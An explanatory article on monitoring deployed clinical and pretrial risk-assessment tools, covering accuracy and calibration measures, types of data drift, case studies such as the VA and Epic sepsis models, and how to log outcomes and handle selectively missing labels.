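# Monitoring Decision-Support Systems After Deployment: Tracking Outcomes, Detecting Drift and Deciding Who Validates

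## What decision-support systems do and how their quality is measured

A decision-support system is software that gives a score, an alert or a recommendation to a person who then makes the decision. Hospitals use them to find patients who may soon need intensive care, and courts use them to estimate how likely a defendant is to miss a hearing. Developers usually test a system on past records before deployment. Monitoring after deployment means checking whether the system still works on later cases, when the patients, equipment, rules or staff habits may have changed.

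### From input to outcome

Software performs only some of the steps between a person's data and that person's outcome. At Stanford Hospital in California, the Epic Deterioration Index, a product of the medical-records company Epic, uses 31 clinical measures from each patient's record to calculate a score between 0 and 100 every 15 minutes. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (Gallo, Shieh and colleagues, 2024) describes how an alert goes to the patient's nurse and physician when the score reaches 65. They meet, work through a checklist of possible causes and consider preventive steps, but no particular action is compulsory. The outcomes, which come later and from other records, are calls to the hospital's rapid response team, transfers to intensive care and cardiac arrests. The study's protocol, *Predicting and Responding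 to Clinical Deterioration in Hospitalized Patients*, therefore treats the system as three parts: the model, the mechanism that delivers its predictions, and the routine that nurses and physicians follow. A fault in any of these parts can leave patients no better off.

Dozens of American jurisdictions give the Public Safety Assessment to judges deciding on release before trial. It uses the defendant's age and eight facts from the criminal record to compute a score from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing a court date, another for the risk of a new arrest, and a yes-or-no flag for violent offences. The scoring is the same everywhere, but each jurisdiction has its own framework for converting scores into a recommendation on release, bail and supervision, so two counties can give a defendant the same scores but different recommendations. The judge then decides, and the outcomes are whether the defendant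 misses a court date or is arrested again.

Judges often depart from the recommendation. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analysed a randomised trial in four Utah counties in which judges saw the assessment for some defendants and not for others. When judges saw the assessment, it recommended release in about 64% of cases. They set cash bail despite that recommendation in 46.1% of all cases, overriding roughly seven in ten recommendations to release. When judges did not see the assessment, they set bail contrary to its recommendation of release in 52.7% of all cases. Anyone assessing the software in such a court has to record the recommendation and the decision separately, because the outcome follows from the decision.

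### Two meanings of "feedback loop"

People reuse outcomes after they have recorded them, and the phrase "feedback loop" covers two quite different kinds of reuse.

In a corrective feedback loop, the deploying organisation (the hospital, court or agency that uses the system) reports outcomes to whoever maintains it, so that they can compare predictions with outcomes and repair the model where they differ. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) gives a rule for this comparison, in which the monitor computes an accuracy measure on recent cases with recorded outcomes and treats the system as degraded if the result is lower than at validation by more than a margin set in advance.

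In a data-shaping feedback loop, the recommendation influences a decision, which in turn affects the data on which developers later train or test the system. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) identifies five points at which this can happen. One is which cases are observed, since a lender learns whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan. Another is the outcome, as when a lender makes default more likely by charging a risky applicant more interest. Retraining alone does not create such a loop. If every case enters the training data regardless of the decision, and the decision does not affect the outcome, Pagan and colleagues classify the system as an open one that only accumulates data.

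When a hospital sends back outcomes to correct its decision-support system, the system's alerts may already have changed those outcomes.

### Counting right and wrong alerts

Suppose a hospital alert scores 1,000 patients and flags 200 as high-risk. If nobody acted on the alerts, 100 of the 1,000 patients would deteriorate, including 60 of those flagged. These counts assume that nobody acts because a risk score, as Imai and colleagues describe it, predicts the bad outcome in the absence of an intervention. Once staff treat the flagged patients, the recorded counts can change, and so can the accuracy calculated from them.

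| | Would deteriorate | Would not deteriorate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 60 | 140 | 200 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 760 | 800 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Three measures come straight from the table.

- Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who would deteriorate: 60 / 200 = 30%.
- Sensitivity is the share of deteriorating patients whom the system flags: 60 / 100 = 60%.
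- Specificity is the share of the remaining patients whom it leaves unflagged: 760 / 900, or about 84%.

Positive predictive value is the proportion of alerts that are followed by the outcome, so a nurse who receives an alert can use it to judge the patient's risk. Sensitivity is calculated among patients who have the outcome and specificity among those who do not, but nobody yet knows which group a patient belongs to when the alert arrives. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) therefore considers predictive values more relevant in the clinic. A positive predictive value of 30% means that seven in ten alerts concern patients who would have been fine, but it is still three times the 10% risk of the average patient on the ward. Real systems can do worse; in the validation study behind Stanford's threshold of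 65, positive predictive value and sensitivity were both 20%.

The most familiar measure, the share of all patients whom the system classifies correctly, is misleading when the outcome is uncommon. The example alert classifies 60 + 760 = 820 patients correctly, or 82%. A system that never flagged anyone would classify 90% correctly but miss every patient with the outcome.

A lower threshold catches more deteriorating patients but produces more false alerts, so choosing one requires a judgement about how bad each kind of error is. Van Calster and colleagues express that judgement through the threshold itself, which is the predicted risk at which the system flags a patient. A threshold of 10% implies that the hospital will accept up to nine false alerts for each true one, so each false alert counts against the system one-ninth as much as a true alert counts for it. If the example hospital uses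 that threshold, its 60 true alerts minus a ninth of its 140 false ones come to about 44, which makes the system as useful as one that found 44 deteriorating patients with no false alerts. Flagging everyone would score 100 − 900/9 = 0, the same as flagging no one. The net benefit is this score divided by the number of patients, which is 0.044 for the example hospital's system.

### Calibration and ranking

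Many systems also give each patient a predicted risk. Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. In a well-calibrated system, about 30% of patients with a predicted 30% risk of deterioration do deteriorate.

Suppose the predicted risks in the example average 30% among the 200 flagged patients and 5% among the other 800. These give 60 + 40 = 100 expected deteriorations, which matches the table in total and in each group. If the predicted risks instead average 20% and 7.5%, the expected total is still 40 + 60 = 100, but flagged patients deteriorate 50% more often than predicted and unflagged patients a third less often. Comparing only the totals would miss this error. Van Calster and colleagues therefore treat a calibration plot, which compares predicted with observed risk across the whole range, as the main tool for assessing calibration.

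Ranking accuracy is a separate property, usually measured by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). If every patient who would deteriorate is paired with every patient who would not, the AUROC is the share of pairs in which the patient who would deteriorate has the higher score, with a tie counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The example contains 100 × 900 = 90,000 pairs. The table shows that 60 × 760 = 45,600 of them are in the right order and 40 × 140 = 5,600 are in the wrong order. In the other 38,800 pairs, both patients are flagged or both are unflagged, so their order depends on their exact scores, which the table does not show. The AUROC could therefore be anywhere from 0.51 to 0.94.

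The AUROC depends only on the order of the predicted probabilities, so it does not measure calibration. Van Calster and colleagues illustrate this with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would not change the AUROC, but it would steer even women at extremely high risk away from the surgery they need. ADNEX's actual probabilities were also too low, though by much less. On 894 women whose data were not used to develop it, the model reached an AUROC of 0.91, but 23% more tumours were malignant than its probabilities implied.

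### Three ways the data can move

All these figures describe one population during one period. To describe how a population changes, statisticians write X for the inputs and Y for the outcome. P(X) is the frequency of each combination of inputs, P(Y) is the frequency of the outcome, and P(Y given X) is the risk of the outcome for people with a particular set of inputs.

Input drift, also known as data drift or covariate shift, is a change in P(X). Guan and colleagues give the example of a model trained on elderly patients and then used on younger ones. If only P(X) changes, P(Y given X) stays fixed, so a patient with given measurements has the same risk as before. Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues (2026) point out in *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models*, a review for a working group at the UK medicines regulator, that the system may still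 rank patients correctly, but the number of alerts can change considerably. If patients in the example ward are sicker, the system may flag 300 of them rather than 200 with no fault in the model.

Real cases often involve more than one kind of drift. A software update to mammography equipment tripled the rate at which an unchanged AI system recalled women for further tests. Rotalinti and colleagues class this as input drift too. Strictly, P(Y given X) must also have changed, because the same pixel values no longer corresponded to the same tissue.

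Outcome drift takes two forms. One is a change in P(Y), the overall frequency of the outcome, as when a disease spreads in an outbreak. The textbook version, label shift, assumes that sick patients and healthy patients each still look the way they did before. If the number who would deteriorate in the example doubles from 100 to 200 under this assumption, sensitivity and specificity do not change. The system flags 120 of the 200 and about 124 of the other 800, so positive predictive value rises from 30% to 49%. Calibration also fails, because a patient whose measurements used to mean a 30% risk now has a risk of about 49%, but the system still displays 30%.

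The other form is a change in P(Y given X), in which people with the same inputs now run a different risk. Text-message reminders of court dates can cause such a change. *Automated Reminders Reduce Incarceration for Missed Court Dates* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial that randomly assigned 5,709 clients of a California public defender to receive automated reminders or none. Judges issued warrants for a missed first court date to 12.1% of those without reminders and 9.7% of those with them. The trial did not test a risk score, but a score that developers fitted before the reminders began would now tend to overstate the risk, because inputs such as age and criminal record are the same with or without a reminder. A change in definitions can have a similar effect on the recorded data. When a profession revises its criteria for a diagnosis, the label (the recorded value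 of the outcome) can change for patients whose condition has not.

These categories overlap. In the outbreak example, the change in P(Y) also altered P(Y given X), which is why calibration failed. In an example from Rotalinti and colleagues, COVID-19 vaccination would make the disease rarer and also change the chance that an infected person dies. They regard working out how much each kind of drift contributes to a loss of accuracy as an unsolved problem. Performance drift, a change over time in measured accuracy or calibration, should therefore be measured directly rather than inferred from a change in the data.

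### Verification and validation

Testing can mean either verification or validation. Verification establishes that software meets its specification. For the Stanford alert, an engineer could feed in artificial records and confirm that the score updates every 15 minutes, and that a score of 65.0 triggers a message but 64.9 does not. Validation establishes that the output is right and useful for its purpose in the setting where people use it. Software can pass every verification test and still fail validation, because the specification may include a threshold or inputs that suit a different hospital. It can also start failing validation later, even if the code doesn't change, because drift happens outside the software.

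Internal validation tests a model on data from the population that supplied its training data. External validation tests it on people from another place, period or setting. Stanford externally validated Epic's model by testing whether the score gave 6 to 18 hours' warning in 6,232 Stanford patients.

A model that performs well in external validation may still not be useful. Van Calster and colleagues argue that good ranking and calibration do not establish that a model can aid decisions. *Man and machine* (2026), on risk assessment in criminal courts, separates three questions: whether the software predicts well, whether it does better than a human, and what happens when a human decides with its help. Sensitivity, calibration and AUROC address the first. Gallo and colleagues studied the third by comparing patients whose highest score fell just above 65 with patients just below it. At that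 threshold, emergencies and transfers to intensive care were 10.4 percentage points less frequent among patients whose teams received an alert (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 20.1 points), but the study found no significant reduction in deaths. The study tested the alert, the meeting and the checklist together, using a score with a positive predictive value of only 20%. An engineer can verify software against a written specification, but judging whether a score helps on a ward or in a courtroom requires knowledge of the work done there. People disagree about how far this makes validation a job for doctors and judges rather than developers.

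## How accuracy changes after a system enters use

A hospital or agency that has validated a decision-support system has reason to recheck it only if its accuracy changes in use. Some of the most detailed figures on such changes come from the US Veterans Health Administration (VA), the public health service for military veterans.

### The Care Assessment Needs score

Every week, the VA's Care Assessment Needs algorithm estimates how likely each veteran in VA primary care is to be hospitalized or die within 90 days. It is a logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs such as age, diagnoses, laboratory results and recent clinic visits and converts the sum into a probability. The software ranks more than five million veterans from 0 to 99 by that probability. Several VA offices treat veterans ranked 90 or above as high-risk, and some track how many of them receive a palliative care visit.

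Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, followed version 2.5, which its developers fitted to records from 2016 and the VA began using in January 2019. They took one score per veteran each December from 2016 to 2020 and looked up the outcomes the following March, which gave 27.8 million observations on 7.2 million people. They recalculated every score with the original weights, so any change in accuracy cannot be due to a change in the formula. The scores for the earliest cohorts are therefore reconstructions, because the VA was not yet using this version in those years.

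At the 90th percentile, positive predictive value fell from 18.3% to 14.3% (95% confidence interval for the fall, 2.8 to 5.1 points), so the number of false alerts for each true one rose from 4.5 to 6. The false-positive rate, which is the share of veterans without the outcome whom the score flags, rose from 8.5% to 8.8%. Kolla and colleagues estimate that this rise added 18,288 false positives, or about 4% of the roughly 470,000 in the last cohort.

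The yearly figures, some of them calculated here from the published counts, are more informative than the two endpoints.

| Scored in December | Outcome frequency | Positive predictive value | Sensitivity | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 3.8% | 18.3% | 48% | 8.5% |
| 2017 | 3.9% | 18.7% | 48% | 8.5% |
| 2018 | 3.9% | 18.4% | 47% | 8.5% |
| 2019 | 3.1% | 15.7% | 50% | 8.7% |
| 2020 | 3.0% | 14.3% | 48% | 8.8% |

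Kolla and colleagues found no significant drift in any measure between the 2016 and 2018 cohorts. They link the later decline to the COVID-19 pandemic, but the largest single-year fall, from 18.4% to 15.7%, came in the cohort scored in December 2019, whose outcomes ran to March 2020. The pandemic can have affected only the last weeks of that period, so something else probably contributed, perhaps a change in how the VA recorded admissions or in which patients it saw. Help for high-risk veterans may also have prevented some admissions, since this was the first cohort scored after version 2.5 had been in use for most of a year. The published figures are not enough to separate these explanations.

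### How much of the fall a rarer outcome explains

Outcome frequency and positive predictive value both fell, whereas both rose in the outbreak example. Applying the 2016 sensitivity (48.4%) and false-positive rate (8.49%) to the outcome frequency of early 2021 (2.97%) gives an estimate of how much the drop in outcome frequency contributed to the drop in positive predictive value.

Among 100,000 veterans, 2,970 would then have the outcome and 97,030 would not. The score would flag 48.4% of those with the outcome (1,438 people) and 8.49% of those without it (8,238 people). Positive predictive value would be 1,438 / 9,676 = 14.9%. The rarer outcome alone therefore accounts for about 3.4 points of the 4.0-point drop.

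The cut-off may explain most of the remaining difference. The calculation produces 9,676 alerts, but a rule that flags the top tenth always produces 10,000, so it would add 324 veterans from just below the old threshold. If none of them had the outcome, positive predictive value would be 14.4%. If they had it as often as the other flagged veterans, it would stay at 14.9%. The observed value was 14.3%, so a loss of ranking ability could explain between 0.1 and 0.6 percentage points of the difference.

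The model's calibration did worsen, however. The average predicted risk was 3.7% in both the first and the last cohort, while the observed frequency fell from 3.8% to 3.0%, so the model overestimated risk by about a quarter in the last cohort. Kolla and colleagues likewise found that ranking, as measured by the AUROC, stayed stable while predictions were poorly calibrated in the highest-risk groups. The lower observed frequency does not necessarily mean that veterans were healthier. If the model flagged someone who stayed at home in 2021 but would have been admitted to hospital in 2017, that person counts as a false positive, even if equally ill.

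A decline in the model and a change in the population therefore call for different responses. If the model has begun to rank patients badly, its maintainers need to find the faulty input or retrain the model, which means fitting its weights again on newer records. If the ranking still holds but the outcome has become rarer, retraining will put largely the same people in the top tenth, and about 14% of them will have the outcome. Recalibration, which adjusts the probabilities but keeps their order, would correct the stated risks without changing who gets flagged. The VA would have to choose between flagging fewer veterans and accepting about six false alerts for each true one. That choice depends on staff time and on what a flagged veteran gains from the attention.

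An experiment by Kolla and colleagues supports the same conclusion. Nineteen inputs had shifted markedly by the end of the period, including office visits, telehealth use and several laboratory and vital-sign measurements. The researchers refitted the model on 2016 data without the inputs they suspected of causing drift, but the decline in performance was no smaller on any measure.

An agency that blames a changing population when the system has become worse at ranking people by risk will keep missing people who need help. The figures that managers already watch may not reveal a problem. The share of high-risk veterans who received a palliative care visit stayed between 2.6% and 2.9% from 2018 to 2020, but among those who received one, the share who were false positives rose from 61.2% to 69.1%.

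Most published measurements of accuracy over time come from health care, but the same arithmetic applies in a court. In the trial by Chohlas-Wood and colleagues, text-message reminders cut warrants for missed first court dates by about a fifth. If a court sent reminders to everyone and missed dates fell by a fifth at every level of risk, a score that flagged a fixed tenth of defendants would lose a fifth of its positive predictive value, even though it ranked them exactly as before. This is a projection, and no one has measured such a decline in a court.

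### The Epic sepsis model

The best-known disappointment in this field is Epic's model for predicting sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Epic released the model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospitalisations, 7% of which involved sepsis, and found an AUROC of 0.63. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*.

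This result shows poor transfer, meaning that the model did worse at a new site than at the ones where Epic had tested it. The test could not have detected decay over time. HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021) reports that the hospitalisations all fell between December 2018 and October 2019, so there was no earlier period at the same site for comparison. A hospital can discover poor transfer before it switches a system on, but it can detect decay only by measuring accuracy repeatedly afterwards.

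Some of the gap came from the definition of sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepted Epic's analysis on its own terms but objected that it defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise. Epic, quoted in Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, replied that a higher alert threshold would reduce false positives. It would, but it would not change the AUROC, which covers all thresholds.

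Accuracy varied widely in later tests elsewhere. The meta-analysis pooled three studies and found an AUROC of 0.65, with a heterogeneity index of 99.7%, so almost none of the variation between results was due to chance. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports a range from 0.47 (worse than chance) to 0.83 (good) for external validations. A hospital therefore could not learn much about the system's accuracy on its own patients from another hospital's results.

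Epic replaced its sepsis prediction model in 2022. Version 1 used antibiotics as an input, and antibiotics often mean that a doctor already suspects an infection. Version 2 combines many small decision trees, and each hospital can tune it on its own past records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested version 2 on 227,091 hospital encounters at four health systems between 2023 and 2025. Version 2's AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for version 1, which ran silently at the same sites.

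The new version still needs local checking. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan would have to set the threshold at a score of 14 and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta at 37. At the thresholds that caught 60% of cases, positive predictive value ranged from 13% to 26% across the four systems. Healthcare organisations have also been slow to switch. In August 2025, by Epic's count, 95 used version 2 and more than 100 still used version 1.

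Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, 2026) ran version 2 at Mass General Brigham, a group of hospitals around Boston, without showing the scores to staff. They evaluated it on the same 198,494 encounters using three standard definitions of sepsis. The AUROC was 0.85 under the definition that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses for surveillance, 0.89 under the one common in research and 0.94 under one based on Medicare's quality measure. A hospital that changed its definition between two annual reviews could therefore see an apparent decline of 0.09 even if its model and patient mix stayed the same. With the definitions held fixed, weekly figures showed no drift over five and a half months.

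### Four clinical systems over two years

Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, took repeated measurements of four systems in live use at one large healthcare organisation over 18 to 24 months. Nobody changed the systems' models or thresholds during that time. System A predicts deterioration on the wards, B predicts sepsis, C supports diagnosis in outpatient clinics, and D uses scans to predict a bad outcome within 30 days. The table gives the results at validation, in the first six months of use and afterwards. A calibration slope of 1 means that predictions are spread out by the right amount, while a slope below 1 means that high predictions tend to be too high and low ones too low.

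| System | AUROC: validation, first six months, later | Calibration slope: validation, first six months, later |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 |
| B | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 |
| C | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 |
| D | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 |

All four got worse on both measures. In A and B, calibration had worsened noticeably within six months while the AUROC had hardly changed, so a hospital that monitored only the AUROC would have noticed the decline late. Outcome rates stayed about the same over time (sepsis, for example, stayed between 6.4% and 7.0%), so the explanation for the VA score does not apply here. Missing inputs and late-arriving data tracked the loss of calibration much more closely than changes in patient demographics did.

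The baseline is validation on historical data, so the first drop may partly reflect the move from historical records to live ones. Comparing the first six months with the later period avoids that problem, and the AUROC still fell by 0.01 to 0.04 between them.

A harder problem is that staff were acting on the outputs, and Kopanitsa did not model the effect of their actions. If a ward team treats high-scoring patients and keeps them out of intensive care, those patients' predicted risks will look too high, and both the slope and the AUROC will drop. A system that was working well could therefore produce the pattern in A and B. C had the smallest fall in AUROC, possibly because its outcome was a confirmed diagnosis, which prompt treatment is less likely to prevent, but four systems are too few to confirm this.

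Kopanitsa also excluded systems that were retrained or had their thresholds changed, so his figures describe models that nobody maintained. He is the sole author and does not identify the products, which makes the results hard for outsiders to check. They are good evidence that accuracy can fall within two years at one institution, but they don't give a rate of decay to expect elsewhere.

### Systems that stayed stable, and the cost of checking

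Other systems have shown no decline. Schinkel, Boerman and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool*, followed a model at Amsterdam's university hospitals that predicts whether a blood culture will find bacteria. The model ran for a year from October 2021, but physicians did not see its output, so it could not influence their decisions. The AUROC averaged 0.78, in line with earlier validations, and no monthly value fell outside the range expected from normal variation. During that year, the share of patients admitted to hospital fell below its expected range, and 328 of the patients had COVID-19, which was absent from the training data.

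That is encouraging, but the test was not sensitive to small declines. The study covered 3,035 visits, or about 250 a month, and roughly 34 of those each month had a positive culture. Monthly AUROC varied between 0.68 and 0.86. With that much variation, the study could easily have missed a decline of 0.04, like the one in Kopanitsa's systems B and D after their first six months.

Two models used around surgery also held up fairly well. *Implementation and prospective performance evaluation of an intraoperative duration prediction model* reports no measurable decline in performance over ten months, even through the annual turnover of staff. In *Prospective validation and real-time implementation of an automated machine learning postoperative mortality prediction model*, the AUROC was modestly lower than in the original work, but the original model covered both inpatients and outpatients, so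 the difference may not be due to the passage of time.

The VA had the longest stable run in any of these studies, with positive predictive value between 18.3% and 18.7% for three successive cohorts. In the fourth it fell by 2.7 percentage points, and nothing in the earlier accuracy figures pointed to a decline. A good record shows how a system coped with past conditions, but it is weak evidence of how the system will cope with the next change in admissions policy or record-keeping.

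It is harder to say whether that justifies the cost of monitoring, partly because the benefit is uncertain. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) reports limited evidence that governance processes reduce patient harm. The studies above establish that accuracy can change, but none of them compares patients at monitored and unmonitored hospitals.

The work needed to monitor accuracy depends mainly on the outcome being tracked. Deaths, VA admissions and blood-culture results are already in the records, so an analyst can count right and wrong alerts once a year with little extra work. Sepsis takes more effort because someone has to fix a definition and check it against patient files. A small hospital may also wait a long time for enough cases to distinguish a real decline in accuracy from noise, and each false alarm about a decline uses up staff time or leads to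 unnecessary retraining.

An annual count therefore seems easy to justify for any system that affects patients' care or defendants' liberty, provided the outcomes are already recorded. Elaborate continuous monitoring is harder to justify for something like a surgery-scheduling tool. Even an annual count should include how often the outcome occurs and the share of people flagged. Without both numbers, nobody at the VA could have told whether the outcome had become rarer or the model was failing.

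## Which outcomes to record, and which are never observed

To count right and wrong alerts each year, the deploying organisation needs a record that links each score to what later happened to the person. It has to choose an outcome, link it to the recommendation and the decision, wait until it is final, and check that the entries are correct. Even a carefully kept record will lack some outcomes, because the decision can prevent anyone from observing them. For example, if a judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody learns whether he would have come back to court.

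### Choosing the outcome

Organisations often want to predict something that is hard to measure, so developers use a proxy, a recorded quantity that stands in for it. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a commercial algorithm that a large American hospital used to pick patients for a programme with dedicated nurses and extra appointments. The programme was for people with complex health needs, but the algorithm predicted each patient's medical costs.

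The algorithm treated Black and White patients alike when judged by costs, but not when judged by health. Among the 5% of patients with the highest scores, costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But at the 97th percentile, where the hospital automatically put patients forward for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients had 3.8. Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of illnesses, possibly because they had poorer access to care or less trust in it. Accurate cost predictions therefore underestimated Black patients' needs. When the researchers simulated a selection without this gap in health, the Black share of patients put forward rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

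Anyone who monitored this system by comparing predicted with actual costs would have found nothing wrong. Obermeyer and colleagues found the error because they also had diagnoses and laboratory results. When they trained new models on different labels, the 3% of patients ranked highest by the total-cost model accounted for 16.5% of all costs, compared with 12.1% for the chronic-illness model. The share of Black patients in the top group differed much more, at 14.1% under the cost model and 26.7% under the illness model. Cost was a defensible label, since the programme existed partly to save money, but a hospital that uses it should also record an outcome closer to the programme's purpose and compare the scores with both. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, a set of consensus recommendations, asks those who document a dataset to state who chose each label,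 how they produced it and whether it is a proxy.

Criminal justice has a similar difficulty with rearrest, the usual proxy for reoffending. Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, examined almost 3.5 million violent incidents known to police in 16 US states. For simple assault, 26% of incidents in Memphis led to an arrest, compared with 54% in and around Nashville. If 100 people in each city each committed one such assault after release, the records would show about 26 rearrests in Memphis and 54 in Nashville, although reoffending was identical. A tool that predicted reoffending perfectly would appear to overestimate risk in both cities, and more so in Memphis.

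If police in a city start making fewer arrests, recorded reoffending falls, and an unchanged tool can seem to have lost its calibration. No single correction would make arrests an accurate measure of reoffending, because the gap between offending and arrest depends on the crime and the place. Police made an arrest in 36% of robberies by White offenders and 19% of those by Black offenders, partly because arrest rates were lower where more of the offenders were Black. Fogliato and colleagues cite evidence that racial minorities face a higher risk of arrest for drug and traffic offences. Some of the variation between places may also arise because some police agencies report only incidents that led to an arrest.

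A missed court date is a better outcome to track in this respect, because the court records who failed to appear. It is still a proxy if the judge's concern is flight. Reminders alone reduced missed dates in the California trial, so some of the people who miss them have evidently just forgotten.

### Linking it to the recommendation and the decision

Few published designs for such a log are detailed. *Phorecaster 365* (Kazemzadeh and Naderi, 2026) describes one that is, for a system that forecasts drug sales and has been tried only on synthetic data. When a planner changes a forecast, the system keeps the original and stores the new value with the reason, the author and the time. It also records the date of an event separately from the date the information reached the system. These rules carry over well to decision-support systems. The table applies them to a court that uses a risk assessment.

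| Field | Invented example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Person and time of scoring | Case 4417, 3 March, 09:10 | Joins the score to the outcome |
| System version and rules for recommendations | Version 2, county rules of January | Separates changes in software from changes in defendants |
| Inputs at that moment, with gaps marked | Age 24, one earlier missed date, one field missing | Allows an analyst to recompute the score |
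| Score and recommendation, and whether the judge saw them | 3 out of 6, release, seen | Shows what could have influenced the judge |
| Decision, who took it and when | Bail of $2,000, Judge B, 3 March | Shows whether the judge overrode the recommendation |
| Reason for any override | No fixed address | Preserves information that the score lacked |
| What then happened | Paid bail, left jail on 12 March | Shows whether the outcome could occur |
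| Outcome, its definition, date of event and date of entry | Missed first hearing, 2 April, entered 5 April | Supplies the label |
| Outcome status | Final, pending, lost or unobservable | Stops missing outcomes from counting as zeros |

The log has to store the inputs as they were when the system produced the score. Clerks later correct criminal records and laboratories revise results, so an analyst who rebuilds the inputs from today's database may test the score on information the system didn't have.

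The judge's decision and the defendant's release need separate fields because a judge who sets bail does not know whether the defendant will pay it. The judge's reason for overriding the recommendation may reveal information that the software lacked, although it does not establish whether the override was right.

Many databases store "no missed court date" as a zero, so a defendant who spent the whole period in jail gets the same zero as one who attended every hearing. The status field distinguishes the two cases. Kazemzadeh and Naderi insist on the same distinction for drug sales, where a zero can mean that nobody wanted the drug or that the pharmacy had none.

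### Waiting until the outcome is final

The VA score covers a 90-day period, and checking its accuracy any sooner is misleading because bad outcomes can become final earlier than good ones. A patient who enters hospital on day 10 has a final outcome that day, but a patient who stays well has one only on day 90.

Suppose a hospital scores 10,000 patients and 300 of them will have the outcome within 90 days, 120 of them in the first 30 days. An analyst who checks on day 30 and counts everyone else as not having the outcome will report a rate of 1.2% instead of 3%. If the analyst excludes patients whose outcomes are pending, only the 120 remain, and the rate is 100%. Neither rate is useful for judging accuracy, so the analyst has to wait until the whole group has passed day 90, and then somewhat longer for late paperwork.

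The wait is much longer for an agency that defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years of release. If its tool became less accurate for people released from January 2025 onwards, the agency would not have final outcomes for the first month's group until the end of January 2027. By then it would have used the faulty scores for two more years and might have replaced the software, in which case the version field would be the only way to tell which system the results describe.

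An earlier outcome, such as arrest within six months, gives a provisional answer. It can be compared fairly only with the six-month figures for previous groups, because the tool's two-year probabilities will always be too high for six months. Faster police work could raise the six-month figure while leaving the two-year figure unchanged, so an early change is a reason to investigate but does not yet measure accuracy. Kazemzadeh and Naderi recommend deciding in advance when an outcome counts as final and measuring accuracy only then. Otherwise a manager can choose the cut-off that makes the system look best.

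### Checking the record

Final entries can still be wrong. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* distinguishes random errors in labels from systematic ones. Random errors make predictions disagree with the record more often, even if the model is as good as before. In the hospital example from the first section, the system flags 200 patients, including 60 of the 100 who would deteriorate. If the record omits a tenth of deteriorations at random, only 54 of the flagged patients have a recorded deterioration, so positive predictive value falls from 30% to 27%. Sensitivity stays at 60% because the record omits the same share of deteriorations among flagged and unflagged patients.

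Systematic errors in recording outcomes can make a system look better than it is. Nurses may watch flagged patients more closely and so write down more of what happens to them. Suppose 100 patients deteriorate and the system flags 60 of them, a sensitivity of 60%. If the record omits 5% of deteriorations among flagged patients and 30% among the others, it contains 57 and 28 deteriorations respectively, and sensitivity appears to be 57 / 85 = 67%.

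A hospital can measure this by drawing random samples of flagged and unflagged patients and having a clinician who has not seen the scores read the patients' full files. It has to include unflagged patients because a review of alerts alone would miss the larger error in this example. It also has to repeat the check periodically, since a new form or billing rule can change how staff record the same event.

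### Outcomes missing because of the decision

File review can recover an event that happened but that someone failed to record, not one that the decision ruled out. In *The Selective Labels Problem*, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) studied cases in which a human decision determines whose outcomes are observed. Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) faced the same difficulty when they compared judges' bail decisions with an algorithm's predictions.

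Suppose a court handles 1,000 defendants. Judges release 700, and 140 of these miss a court date, so the observed rate of missed dates is 20%. Nobody knows what the 300 detained defendants would have done. If all of them would have appeared, the rate with everyone released would have been 140 / 1,000 = 14%. If none would have appeared, it would have been 440 / 1,000 = 44%. The records alone are consistent with any rate in between. A larger sample does not narrow this range, because 100,000 defendants in the same proportions would give the same result.

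The problem is worse for measures of accuracy, because judges tend to detain the people the tool flags as high-risk. The next table divides the same defendants by whether the tool flagged them.

| | Defendants | Released | Missed court | Detained | Rate among released | Possible rate if all released |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 200 | 60 | 24 | 140 | 40% | 12% to 82% |
| Not flagged | 800 | 640 | 116 | 160 | 18% | 14.5% to 34.5% |
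| Total | 1,000 | 700 | 140 | 300 | 20% | 14% to 44% |

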